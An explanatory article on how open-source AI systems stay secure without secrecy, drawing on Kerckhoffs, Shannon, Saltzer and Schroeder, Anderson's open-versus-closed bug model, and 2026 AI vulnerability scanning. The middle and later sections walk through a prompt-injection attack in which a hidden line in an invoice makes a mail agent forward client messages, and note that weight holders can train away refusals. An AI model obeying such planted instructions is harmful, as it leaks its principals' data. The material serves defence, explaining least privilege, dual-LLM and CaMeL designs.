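# Open-source AI systems whose safety does not depend on secrecy

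## What does it mean for safety not to depend on secrecy?

An open-source AI system is software built around an AI model, with code that anyone may download, read and reuse. Often the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, are public too. People who want to attack or misuse such a system can first study it on their own computers, so its safety cannot depend on their not knowing how it works. Security engineers have a rule, older than computers, that a system should stay safe even when everything about it except its keys is public.

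Safety here means both that nobody can turn the system against the people it works for and that nobody can use it to do serious harm to others. The old rule is a good guide to protecting the system's owner, but a much poorer one to preventing misuse once the weights are public.

### From ciphers to computers

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a military cipher. It had to be unbreakable in practice, work over the telegraph, be portable enough for one person to operate and be simple enough to use under strain. Correspondents had to be able to memorise the key and change it whenever they liked. The system itself had to work without being secret, so that it could fall into enemy hands without trouble, a requirement now known as Kerckhoffs's principle.

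By secrecy, Kerckhoffs meant hiding the tables, codebooks and devices that officers needed to apply the cipher, not hiding the key. His reasoning was mostly about the number of people involved. If many officers carry the codebook, the enemy may capture a copy in any engagement, so the secret will not last even if no clerk takes a bribe. He wanted the War Ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. An encyclopedia entry by Petitcolas, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern version, in which security must depend only on the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge.

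Keys and mechanisms are treated so differently mostly because of what happens after a leak. A key is short, known to few people and easy to change. The mechanism sits in every copy of the device or program, and an enemy who has learned it can't be made to forget it. Kerckhoffs tells of a Spaniard who stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet during the war in Spain and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. If the secret is a codebook, recovering from such a theft means compiling a new book and getting it to every post, whereas correspondents who rely on a memorised word only have to agree on another.

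Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys essential but warned against relying on it amid the accidents of a long campaign. Until the key is changed, an enemy who has it can read each new dispatch at once, and a new key cannot protect messages the enemy has already read.

Claude Shannon's 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* gave the idea a mathematical form. Shannon defined a cipher as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ. The key is the index i, and enciphering a message M with it produces the cryptogram E = TᵢM. He assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy has the whole family and the probability of each key, and lacks only the value of i. Shannon called this assumption pessimistic and hence safe, and realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect others to discover the system. The assumption is also weaker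 than it seems, because if the enemy cannot tell which of several types of cipher is in use, the choice of type counts as part of the key.

Under this definition, a system with only one key has no secrecy, because the intended receiver and the codebreaker have the same information. Even a huge number of keys does not guarantee secrecy. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, but Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted English normally leave only one plausible message. Kerckhoffs had already shown how to break such ciphers by starting with the most common letter. The principle is a test that many designs fail, and publishing a weak design does not make it stronger.

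In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the MIT computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder extended the rule from ciphers to shared computers and called it open design. They wrote that protection should depend on possession of keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, rather than on attackers' ignorance. Many people can then review the mechanism without endangering it, and a sceptical user can check that the system is adequate before relying on it. They added that secrecy is unrealistic for any widely distributed system, and open-source software is such a system. The opposite practice, relying on hiding how a system works to protect it, is called security through obscurity.

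Open design is one of eight principles in the paper. The other seven are these:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple enough for people to inspect it line by line.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object for authority.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys, so that no single mistake or betrayal opens the lock.
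- Least privilege: give each program and each user only the access that the job requires.
- Least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on.
- Psychological acceptability: make the protection easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly.

Saltzer and Schroeder also borrowed two ideas from physical security that fit computers imperfectly. Work factor compares the effort needed to break in with the attacker's resources. Trying all 456,976 four-letter passwords would take someone typing at a terminal a long time, but a machine that tries a million a second would finish in less than half a second. Compromise recording means reliably recording that a break-in happened instead of preventing it. That is hard to guarantee when a clever intruder can erase the traces. They offered all of this as warnings rather than absolute rules, because nobody knew how to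 build a large system without flaws.

### The parts of an AI system

An AI system has more parts than a cipher, so "public except for the keys" means little until one specifies which parts are public and which count as keys. For example, an accounting firm might run an open-source mail assistant on its own server. The assistant reads one inbox, drafts replies and can send mail.

When a message arrives, the harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, fetches it from the mail server using a credential, in this case an access token that the server accepts as proof of authority. A filter scans the message for signs of fraud. The harness then builds a prompt by combining the message with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions for handling the firm's mail. The model turns the prompt into text. If that text contains a request to send a mail, the harness checks the request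 against the tool permissions, a list of the actions that the model may trigger, and either sends the mail or refuses. A developer produced the model's weights earlier, using training code and training data.

Suppose the firm has picked a model with public weights whose developer has kept the training code and data private. The parts then sort as follows.

| Part | In the mail assistant | Status | If outsiders obtain it |
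|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Program that fetches mail, builds prompts and carries out actions | Public | They already have it |
| Weights | A downloadable language model | Public, and beyond recall | They already have it; a new version does not erase old copies |
| Training code and data | Held by the model's developer | Secret, but the firm's protection does not rest on it | The firm changes nothing |
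| System prompt | Default text in the code, plus the firm's own additions | Public, or best treated as public | The firm can rewrite it, but should not need to |
| Filters | Programs that scan incoming and outgoing mail | Code public; settings secret and replaceable | The firm changes the settings |
| Tool permissions | Read one inbox; send only to addresses on a client list | Readable without harm; only the firm can change them | The firm changes nothing |
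| Credentials | Access token for the mail server | Secret and replaceable | The firm revokes the token and issues another |

Only the credentials are keys in Kerckhoffs's sense. A password does not belong in the system prompt, because the prompt is part of the model's input and the model may repeat it to anyone who asks in the right way.

A cipher has no counterpart to tool permissions. A stranger can read the permission list and gain nothing, as long as they cannot edit it. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish the unauthorized release of information from its unauthorized modification. The firm has to guard its token against release and its permission list against modification. An AI system whose only secret is a token can still be well protected if the right people keep control of its rules.

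The table also shows how open source differs from open weights, although people often call any downloadable model open source. An open-source harness can send its prompts over the network to a model whose weights a company keeps private on its own servers. A developer can also publish only a model's weights. Anyone can run and alter such an open-weight model, but outsiders cannot retrace how the developer trained it or inspect the training data. Some projects publish the code, the weights, the training process and the training data.

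Weights are also harder to review than code. A programmer can find the line in the harness that checks the permission list, but a large model consists of billions of numbers, none of which can be read as a rule about what the model will refuse to do. Publishing weights is valuable because it lets outsiders test the model and experiment on its internals, but it falls short of the inspection that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind when they recommended open designs.

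### Outside attackers and weight holders

An outside attacker does not operate the system and cannot change its code, weights or permissions. For the accounting firm, this might be a stranger who mails an invoice with a line of hidden text telling the assistant to forward the last ten client messages to an unfamiliar address. This attack is called prompt injection. The attacker plants text in data that an AI system reads, and the system obeys it as if it were an instruction.

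Shannon would assume that the stranger knows the system and has read the harness, downloaded the same model, and tried out phrasings on their own machine until one worked. That phrasing may well work on the firm's copy too, so that the model generates a request to send the mail. The harness then checks the address against the client list, does not find it, and blocks the request. Knowing the list does not help the stranger. Having a copy of the model does not help either, because changes to it do not affect the firm's copy. To get further this way, they would need the firm's token or control of its server.

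Kerckhoffs's principle applies almost unchanged to outside attackers, and in much the same way to users of a hosted chatbot. Someone who tries a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, still has to go through an operator who runs the filters and can close the account or replace the model.

However, the protection extends only as far as the keys and permissions do. If the hidden text makes the assistant send a false statement to a client on the list, the check passes. A model's trained habit of refusing has no key, and anybody who finds the right words can get past it. That makes it a little like the cipher with a single key, though this is only an analogy, since Shannon was writing about messages. If the firm let the assistant write to any address and trusted the model to spot bad requests, its clients' mail would be safe only until somebody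 found a phrase that worked. The principle of least privilege covers how narrow the permissions should be.

A weight holder is someone who has a copy of the model's weights and can run or alter it without the developer's consent. A weight holder can also be an outside attacker, as the stranger with the invoice was, but the two roles raise different problems. The stranger rehearsed on a private copy in order to attack the firm's system. A weight holder who wants the model's own abilities, for example to write malicious software, needs only the private copy.

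Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around the thing of value, with a door and a guard who asks each visitor for proof of authority. In the simplest computer they describe, hardware confines every program to its own region of memory, and only the supervisor program, which runs with a privileged bit turned on, can change the boundaries. A weight holder running a model on a private machine has the supervisor's power. Without needing a key, they can delete the filter, rewrite the system prompt, grant every permission, and train the model further to weaken its refusals. Any remaining safeguard has to be in the weights themselves and withstand someone who is free to edit them.

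The level of protection closest to this in the 1975 paper is what Saltzer and Schroeder called "putting strings on information", which means controlling what people do with information after they have legitimately received it. Their example is a taxpayer who gives income figures to a tax adviser and does not want them passed to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They found that computer systems with such controls were rare and the mechanisms incomplete, while legal agreements often imposed such restrictions. A licence that forbids certain uses of a downloaded model is a legal restriction of this kind, and it restrains people who have something to lose in court.

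A developer who keeps a closed model's weights on its own servers, and relies on filters there to prevent misuse, is relying on the secrecy of the weights. The weights are more like Kerckhoffs's codebook than his key, because a complete copy, often a very large file, has to be available wherever the developer runs the model. Replacing stolen weights also does little good, since they go on working after the developer has trained a successor, whereas a stolen password stops working once the bank changes it. The developer may still be right to keep the weights closed, because an imperfect barrier can be worth having when the harm is grave. But that judgement depends on how well the developer can guard a file, and Kerckhoffs's principle does not support it.

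### What secrecy can add

The principle requires a system to stay safe if its design gets out, but it does not require anyone to publish the design. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged this in a footnote, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a university course in computer security. They noted that some people, especially those used to military security, accepted that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance but still wanted its design kept secret, because secrecy might make penetration significantly harder and, above all, increase the risk of detection.

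The detection half of that argument is probably the stronger one. An attacker who lacks the design has to probe the live system, where failed attempts can leave traces in the operator's logs, while an attacker who has it can test attacks privately first. The accounting firm gives up most of this advantage by running public code with a public model, but it can keep some by leaving its filter settings unpublished. It can also add a decoy address to the client list that no legitimate message would use, and raise an alarm when the assistant tries to write to it. Neither measure helps against someone who only wants a private copy of the model.

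Such secrets are acceptable because leaking them would do little harm. If the firm's filter settings leaked, it would lose some early warning and pick new settings, but the harness would still block client mail to a stranger's address. Suppose instead that the assistant forwarded the whole inbox to anyone whose message included a certain unpublished phrase, and that the firm considered this safe because no outsider knew about the phrase. The phrase would then work as a password, although nobody had chosen it, guarded it or planned to change it as one.

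## Does publishing the code help attackers or defenders more?

The harness in the accounting firm's mail assistant is ordinary software, so it has bugs. Some bugs are vulnerabilities, which an attacker can use to make the program do something its owner forbids, such as sending mail without checking the client list. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the firm should not count on attackers missing them. But the principle doesn't settle whether publishing the code gives attackers more bugs to use or fewer.

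### Many eyes and blueprints

Supporters of open source say that publishing code leads to fewer security holes. When anyone can read the code, a user who runs into a fault can trace it and propose a fix, and a researcher can look for holes without asking permission. The programmer Eric Raymond summarized this argument as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Opponents answer that attackers can read the code too, and that defenders have to close every hole because an attacker needs only one.

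Both claims are true, so the answer depends on which effect is larger. In 2002 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that the two effects are the same size under fairly ordinary assumptions.

### Why the two effects can cancel

Testers find the easiest bugs first. Ten minutes of testing may reveal a bug that appears about once every ten minutes, but rarer bugs take longer to find. Engineers who build safety-critical systems use the rule of thumb that a large program needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for 100,000 hours between failures.

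Suppose that bug i causes a failure at a rate of εᵢ per hour of random testing, and that programmers fix each bug as soon as it appears and add no new ones. The bug's chance of surviving t hours of testing is then e^(−εᵢt), and the program's failure rate, E, is the sum of εᵢe^(−εᵢt) over all the bugs. The number of bugs left, N, falls at the rate E, so N + Et changes at the rate t·dE/dt. Because E is falling, N + Et can only shrink from its starting value of N₀, the original number of bugs. Et can therefore never exceed N₀.

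That gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Anderson went further and argued that in a large program Et stays close to some constant K for a very long stretch of testing, so that

E ≈ K/t.

This assumes that the bugs are spread evenly from easy to hard, with about as many taking 10 to 100 hours to find as 100 to 1,000. That isn't true of every possible program. If all the bugs were equally hard to find, the failure rate would drop exponentially and the program would soon have almost no bugs left.

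Suppose that closing the code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If defenders also have to work without the source, they accomplish in t hours only what they could have done in t/λ hours with it. An attacker who had the source would then find holes at the rate λK/t. But the attackers don't have it either, so they work λ times more slowly and find holes at the rate (1/λ) × (λK/t) = K/t, the same rate as with open code.

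With λ = 10, K = 10 and 10,000 hours of testing, the arithmetic looks like this.

| Who has the source | Testing achieved, in hours with source | Average time for an attacker to find a hole |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,000 hours |
| Neither side | 1,000 | 1,000 hours |
| Defenders only | 10,000 | 10,000 hours |
| Attackers only | 1,000 | 100 hours |

The first two rows show Anderson's result. The last row shows what happens if a thief steals the code from a vendor that relied on outside testers who never saw it.

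### What breaks the symmetry

Anderson did not think that real systems behave like the first two rows. A later version of the paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, compares his result to a theorem that every well-behaved auction raises the same amount of money under ideal conditions. In practice, governments that sold mobile-phone spectrum under slightly different rules raised very different sums. Such a theorem is useful for showing which departures from the ideal matter.

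One departure is that a company always has its own source, so closing the code puts it in the third row of the table, not the second. Suppose the owner does t hours of testing and outside volunteers, who need the source, would do another v. If the code is open, attackers find holes at the rate K/(t + v). If it is closed, the volunteers can't test, and the rate is K/(λt). Opening the code is safer only if v is greater than (λ − 1)t. At λ = 10, volunteers would have to do more than nine hours of useful testing for every hour the owner does. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems, which lowers the threshold to between two and four hours.

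Anderson expected outsiders' testing to exceed the staff's easily, even without the source code. A large commercial product might have a few dozen paid testers and tens of thousands of outside ones, whose efforts would soon far exceed the staff's even if λ were 100. It is much less obvious that outsiders would do more testing than the staff of a small company's web service, especially now that the company can rent automated testers.

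The model also assumes that programmers fix each bug immediately, but Anderson notes that IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe operating systems only after the eighth report. He also observes that most network attacks of the time used holes for which a fix already existed. Finding more bugs doesn't help much if the fixes arrive late or users don't install them, and in an open project attackers can see from the fix where the hole was.

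The benefit of public scrutiny also depends on how much scrutiny the code actually gets, which may be less than its licence allows. Volunteers mostly fix the failures that annoy them, and Anderson doubted that they would study the Linux drivers for smartcards as hard as an enemy government might. But he thought that programmers who expect strangers to read their work might write better code to begin with, which would lower K.

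A large number of bugs can give the attacker an advantage whether the code is open or closed. Anderson gives the example of a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find. An attacker needs about a thousand hours to find one of them. A defender who spends a million hours will find roughly a thousand, and the chance that these include the attacker's bug is about one in a thousand.

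Finally, λ depends on whether the attacker can get a copy of the program. Customers who install a closed program receive it as machine code, which an attacker can reverse-engineer. A hosted service runs on its owner's servers, so outsiders have no program file to study. Corbridge points out in *Update #47*, a newsletter post about Cal.com's decision, that an attacker then sees only the web pages, the public interfaces and the occasional leaked error message, and has to guess at the rest. For the server side of such a service, λ is probably well above 5.

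### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it withheld from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested it. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and told the model, in effect, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, formed a guess, ran the program to test it, and wrote a report if the test confirmed the guess. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. Another copy then screened the reports for bugs that were real and important.

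The oldest bug they describe had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When a computer receives data over the internet, it can acknowledge to the sender which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked where an acknowledged stretch ended but not where it began. An attacker could send a starting point so far out of range that OpenBSD's arithmetic overflowed and the point registered as both before the gap and after the last byte received. OpenBSD would then delete the only entry in the list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash. A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

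To exploit a bug, an attacker needs a working method of using it to break in, called an exploit. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, produced working exploits for a set of Firefox bugs twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, though the test left out the browser's outer layers of defence. The new model also found a 17-year-old bug in the operating system FreeBSD and, without further human help, wrote an exploit that gave a stranger on the internet full control of the server. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to check Anthropic's claims and agrees that the model was a major advance in writing exploits.

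Anthropic, which sells AI models, published the post when maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the bugs, so outsiders could check few of the details. It did publish cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased reports, which will let readers confirm later that the reports already existed. Professional reviewers examined 198 findings and gave 89% of them exactly the same severity rating as the model had.

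Most of the bugs in the post come from open-source programs, but this doesn't necessarily support the blueprint argument, because the model also found vulnerabilities in closed browsers and operating systems. Carlini and colleagues gave it the closed programs as machine code, and it reconstructed plausible source code and searched that. They don't say how much longer this took, so their results give no value for λ. Still, hiding the source of a program that customers can install clearly protects it less than it used to.

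They also suggest that defences which work by making an attack tedious will weaken, because tedium doesn't slow a model down, while hard barriers will keep more of their value. The code of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, is entirely public. Several thousand scans of it found holes that attackers could reach over a network, but the kernel's layered defences stopped the model from exploiting any of them remotely. Keeping source code secret protects a system mostly by making attacks tedious.

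### Cal.com closes its code

A week after that announcement, Cal.com closed its main codebase, which had been open source for five years. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, its chief executive, Pumfleet, argued that finding a vulnerability once took a skilled person a lot of time, whereas anyone can now point an AI system at public code and have it search methodically. He compared open source to handing out "the blueprints to the vault". Security start-ups were selling such scanners, but each one found different problems, so the company could not tell when its code was secure. It decided that it could not keep risking its customers' data. Pumfleet admitted that closing the code was not a perfect solution.

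Cal.com kept a version for hobbyists, Cal.diy, under an open licence. The code that handles customers' data had already diverged from the public version, with major rewrites of the parts that check users' identities and store their information. It's FOSS, a news site about open-source software, remarks that the public code and the running service had become fairly different. This difference makes old public copies less useful to attackers, but it also means that volunteers who read the public code had not been checking everything the company ran.

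Pumfleet's main example also mixes up two bugs. He wrote that AI had found a 27-year-old bug in "the BSD kernel" and built working exploits within hours. The 27-year-old bug was in OpenBSD and lets an attacker crash a machine. The exploit that took over a server used the younger bug in FreeBSD. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument much, since both bugs were real and both systems were open.

FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* (2026) called Cal.com's decision to close its code security through obscurity, and pointed out that an AI model had recently found a bug in a program from 1986 given only its machine code. This is a good objection to closing software that people install, but it is weaker against Cal.com, which can keep its server program to itself.

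Discourse (2026), which makes and hosts open-source forum software, argues that much of a web application runs in the user's browser, where attackers can read it whatever the licence. It adds that the owner can run the same scanners as the attackers, and run them first. Discourse has an AI model go through hundreds of components one at a time. Before a human looks at a suspected hole, an agent must write a test that demonstrates it on a working copy of the software. One monthly release fixed 50 security issues found this way. A full scan would cost about $2,000 at retail prices but came to around $50 on a subscription. The year before, Discourse had spent tens of thousands of dollars on outside reviews that it considered worse.

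This is strong evidence that an open project with paid staff can keep up, but weaker evidence that open code is safer, because Cal.com can scan its own code just as cheaply after closing it. In the earlier formula, cheap scanning raises t for every owner, so the case for publishing depends on v, the work of outsiders. Discourse says that hundreds of outside developers have contributed security patches over the years, but it doesn't compare what they found with what its own scans found. Most of its 13 years without signs of harm from openness also came before the new scanners existed.

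Pumfleet and Discourse disagree most sharply over whether scanners find the same bugs. Discourse expects its scans to catch the kinds of holes that an attacker's AI would find. If that's right, an owner who scans first and patches quickly is fairly safe with public code. If each tool finds different holes, as Pumfleet reports, a clean scan is much weaker evidence of safety, and attackers with the source code and a different tool may still find holes the owner missed. Anderson described a similar pattern among human testers years ago, when he wrote that a second tester often finds new bugs right away in a program that the first had tested until it seemed reliable.

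Discourse also suspects that companies in Cal.com's position have business reasons for closing their code, such as stopping competitors from copying it. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether the security argument is correct. Discourse has a commercial interest in its answer too.

### Finding bugs is now easier than fixing them

The best data on what happens after an AI finds a bug come from Anthropic, which has been scanning open-source projects and reporting the results to their maintainers, the people who review changes and release new versions. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, and Openwall (2026), which archives security announcements, has the figures for May.

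| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Some of the backlog is recent, but even if all 629 patches went to the 1,596 bugs that maintainers had heard about by 22 May, 967 of those bugs would still have had no known fix more than five months later. The software industry usually gives maintainers 90 days before details become public. The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, since Anthropic can miss unannounced fixes and 3,225 of the reports were sent without an independent check and may include false alarms.

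In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the average time to patch a serious bug at two weeks, but that average leaves out bugs that were still unpatched. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported to them by then. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports. They also get AI-written patches. In a talk about open source, the software developer apenwarr (2026) described people who have never programmed sending in changes that they haven't reviewed and don't understand.

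Findings are also held up before they reach maintainers. By November Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94%. These reviews had led to only 1,862 reports to maintainers. VulnCheck, a security company that examined the project after five months, said that maintainers had fixed just 0.8% of the findings, but it counted all the findings, most of which no maintainer had seen. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches odd and objected that Anthropic was asking readers to trust data it would not release. Anthropic has since published details of many individual bugs, but the totals are still Anthropic's own figures.

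Organisations that pay people to fix their own code have done much better. Anthropic says that companies using one of its tools patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, though it doesn't say how many they found but didn't patch. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Firefox and Discourse are open source, but like those companies, and unlike many volunteer projects, they have paid staff who can release a fix without waiting for anybody else.

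The figures weaken the simple form of the many-eyes argument, because extra readers are little help to a maintainer who can't get through the reports already in the queue. An accounting firm choosing a harness would learn more from how quickly its maintainers release fixes than from how many people have read the code. The figures don't show that closed code is safer, though, and Anthropic gives no matching count of unfixed bugs in closed products.

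Anderson proposed a more direct test, comparing how reliable the open and closed versions of a program became after it split. Cal.com and Cal.diy are now such a pair, but an imperfect one. The closed version already had rewritten login and data-handling code when they split, so a difference in their security records could come from the rewrites.

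## How does least privilege protect an agent whose code is public?

Even if the maintainers fixed every bug in the accounting firm's harness, the mail assistant's model would still read messages from strangers, and those messages can change what the model does without exploiting a bug. The firm therefore has to assume that the model will sometimes issue harmful requests. Least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of granting only the access a job requires, limits the damage those requests can do.

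The assistant is an agent, a language model that acts through tools in a loop, with the result of each action added to the next prompt.

### Why the model cannot guard itself

A language model receives the firm's standing instructions, a partner's request and a stranger's invoice as a single stream of text, and no marking forces it to obey some words and only read the others. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form's text to the database separately, but nobody has found a reliable way to do the same with a language model.

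Developers can train a model to ignore most planted instructions, and the firm can have a second model screen incoming mail. Both measures help, but an attacker can still succeed with the attacks they miss, and Willison writes that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". One purpose-built filter stopped every stock attack on a small OpenAI model. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) then used another model to rewrite the attacks, and 28% succeeded.

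Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy. It has authority that the attacker lacks, and the attacker tricks it into using that authority for them. Here, the assistant is allowed to send mail from the firm's account and the stranger is not. The firm can give the assistant less authority and have ordinary software check how it uses the authority it keeps.

### Limits outside the model

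Least privilege starts with narrowing the agent's credential. A token for the whole mail account lets its holder read, send and delete everything. A scoped token allows only a smaller job, such as reading one folder or saving drafts without sending them. The harness keeps the token and attaches it to each request, so the model never sees it, and the mail server refuses any request outside the token's scope. With a token that only saves drafts, a model under a stranger's influence can write a bad draft but can't send it. Making the token expire after an hour also limits how long a thief can use it.

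In a sandbox, the operating system blocks a program from every file and network address the owner has not allowed. Sandboxes matter most for agents that run code they have just written. But a sandbox allows or blocks whole channels, not individual messages. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox allows outgoing email, a planted instruction can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible email.

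*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes how an assistant can also leak data just by showing the user a picture. To display a picture from the web, the user's computer requests it from an address, and a planted instruction can make the model put private text into that address. The server's owner can then read the text in the server's logs. The firm therefore has to restrict which links and images the assistant may display, as well as where it may send mail.

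The harness can also ask a person to approve an action before taking it, which makes sense for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as paying an invoice or deleting a mailbox. The request should show the actual recipient and attachment, because the model's description of them may come from the attacker. Willison doubted that approval would work for everything an assistant does, because people use assistants to avoid tedium and will learn to click OK without reading if they have to confirm every step. He noted that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

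### One planted instruction, with full permissions

Suppose Harcourt, a client of the firm, emails to ask for a document and says where to send it. Below the request, Harcourt has pasted a supplier's invoice. The supplier has hidden instructions in the invoice to forward the last ten client messages to an outside address, and to give that address if anyone asks where the document should go. A partner at the firm then tells the assistant to send Harcourt the document they asked for, at the address they gave.

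If the assistant has a token for the whole account and may write to anyone, the attack can go like this:

1. The harness fetches Harcourt's email and adds it to the prompt, so that the partner's request and the hidden line are now part of the same text.
2. The model follows the hidden line and asks for the last ten client messages. The harness has the authority to fetch them, and does.
3. The model asks to send them to the outside address, and the harness sends them.
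4. The model sends the document as well and reports that the job is done. The partner sees nothing wrong.

Every component except the model did exactly what its programmers intended.

### Keeping the planner away from the mail

Willison's dual-LLM pattern uses two language models. The privileged model receives the partner's request and can call tools, but it never reads the mail, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, stores each piece of untrusted text under a name such as $VAR1 and shows the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can have the quarantined model summarize $VAR1 and the controller display the summary, without reading either text. The controller may pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if it can check that answer, for example because the answer has to be one of five fixed categories.

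In the Harcourt case, the privileged model plans to fetch the email, find out from it which document to send and where, and then fetch and send that document. The agent doesn't forward the ten client messages, because the plan has no step for forwarding them and the privileged model never reads the line containing that request.

The document itself isn't safe, though. The quarantined model reads the hidden line and may return the supplier's address, in which case the controller sends the document there. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system called CaMeL to fix it.

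CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. Simplified, the program for Harcourt's request would be:

```
message  = get_latest_email(sender="Harcourt")
doc_name = ask_quarantined("Which document do they want?", message)
address  = ask_quarantined("Where should it go?", message)
document = get_file(doc_name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
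```

A special interpreter in the harness runs this program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The designers call these labels capabilities. An outsider wrote `message`, so the interpreter labels it untrusted. The interpreter computed `address` from `message`, so `address` is untrusted too, whatever it contains. The label on `document` lists the people allowed to read it.

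Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. The firm's policy for `send_email` might allow an address that the partner typed or that is on the client list, provided the recipient is allowed to read the attachment. The supplier's address fails the first condition, so the harness stops and prompts the partner about it.

The plain client list from the earlier example would also have caught this address. Labels add protection when the recipient and the document's owner are both on the list. If the hidden line gets the quarantined model to name another client's tax return as the document, a check on the address alone would let the return go to Harcourt. CaMeL can stop it because the return's label doesn't list Harcourt as a reader.

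| What the hidden line asks for | Full permissions | Dual LLM | CaMeL with these policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward ten old client messages | Can happen | Not in the plan | Not in the plan |
| Send the document to the supplier | Can happen | Can happen | Harness stops and asks |
| Send Harcourt another client's file | Can happen | Can happen | Harness refuses |
| Put a false figure in a summary for the partner | Can happen | Can happen | Can happen |

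### Why reading the code does not help the supplier

Like the stranger with the invoice, the supplier can study the code and practise on copies of the models until they find wording that makes the quarantined model return any text they like. But the interpreter labels that text by its source, so an address is still untrusted even if it comes with the words "the partner has approved this". No wording can add a step to the plan, because the planner doesn't read the email. To get further, the supplier would have to change the client list, the partner's request or the interpreter, all of which the firm controls.

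This argument depends on a correct interpreter. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found two ways in which CaMeL can leak information, one of them through dependencies that the interpreter fails to track. Outsiders can find such faults in a program of ordinary size, and maintainers can repair them.

Even without such controls, an attacker may gain little from knowing the system. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack on an undefended agent, using a message that addressed the model and its user by name. The attack succeeded 47.7% of the time with both names right and 45.8% with no names. A wrong name cut the rate to about 23%, but an attacker who doesn't know the names can leave them out. Hiding which model the firm uses would therefore have lowered the attack's success rate by about two percentage points.

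A stricter test assumes that the attacker already controls the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) put the malicious tool call directly into the agent's loop instead of trying to persuade the model to make it, so the outcome depended mainly on the checks outside the model. This is probably the right way to test a harness that runs an open-weight model, since the harness cannot pass merely because the attacker failed to find a prompt that works. Some attacks failed even without a defence, because the agent had not yet fetched the data that the malicious call needed.

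### What AgentDojo measures

Most of the evidence on these defences comes from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace that Debenedetti and colleagues built to test agents. Its first version had four settings: office work, the chat program Slack, travel booking and banking. They contained 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying the bill in a certain file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The researchers paired each task with each attacker goal in the same setting, which gave 629 security cases. A later version has more attacker goals and 949 cases.

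In each case the agent calls simulated tools, some of which return text containing a planted instruction. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent finished its task and whether the attacker got what they wanted. The researchers didn't use a language model as the judge because an instruction that took over the agent might take over the judge too. The two main measures are utility, the share of tasks the agent completes, and the attack success rate.

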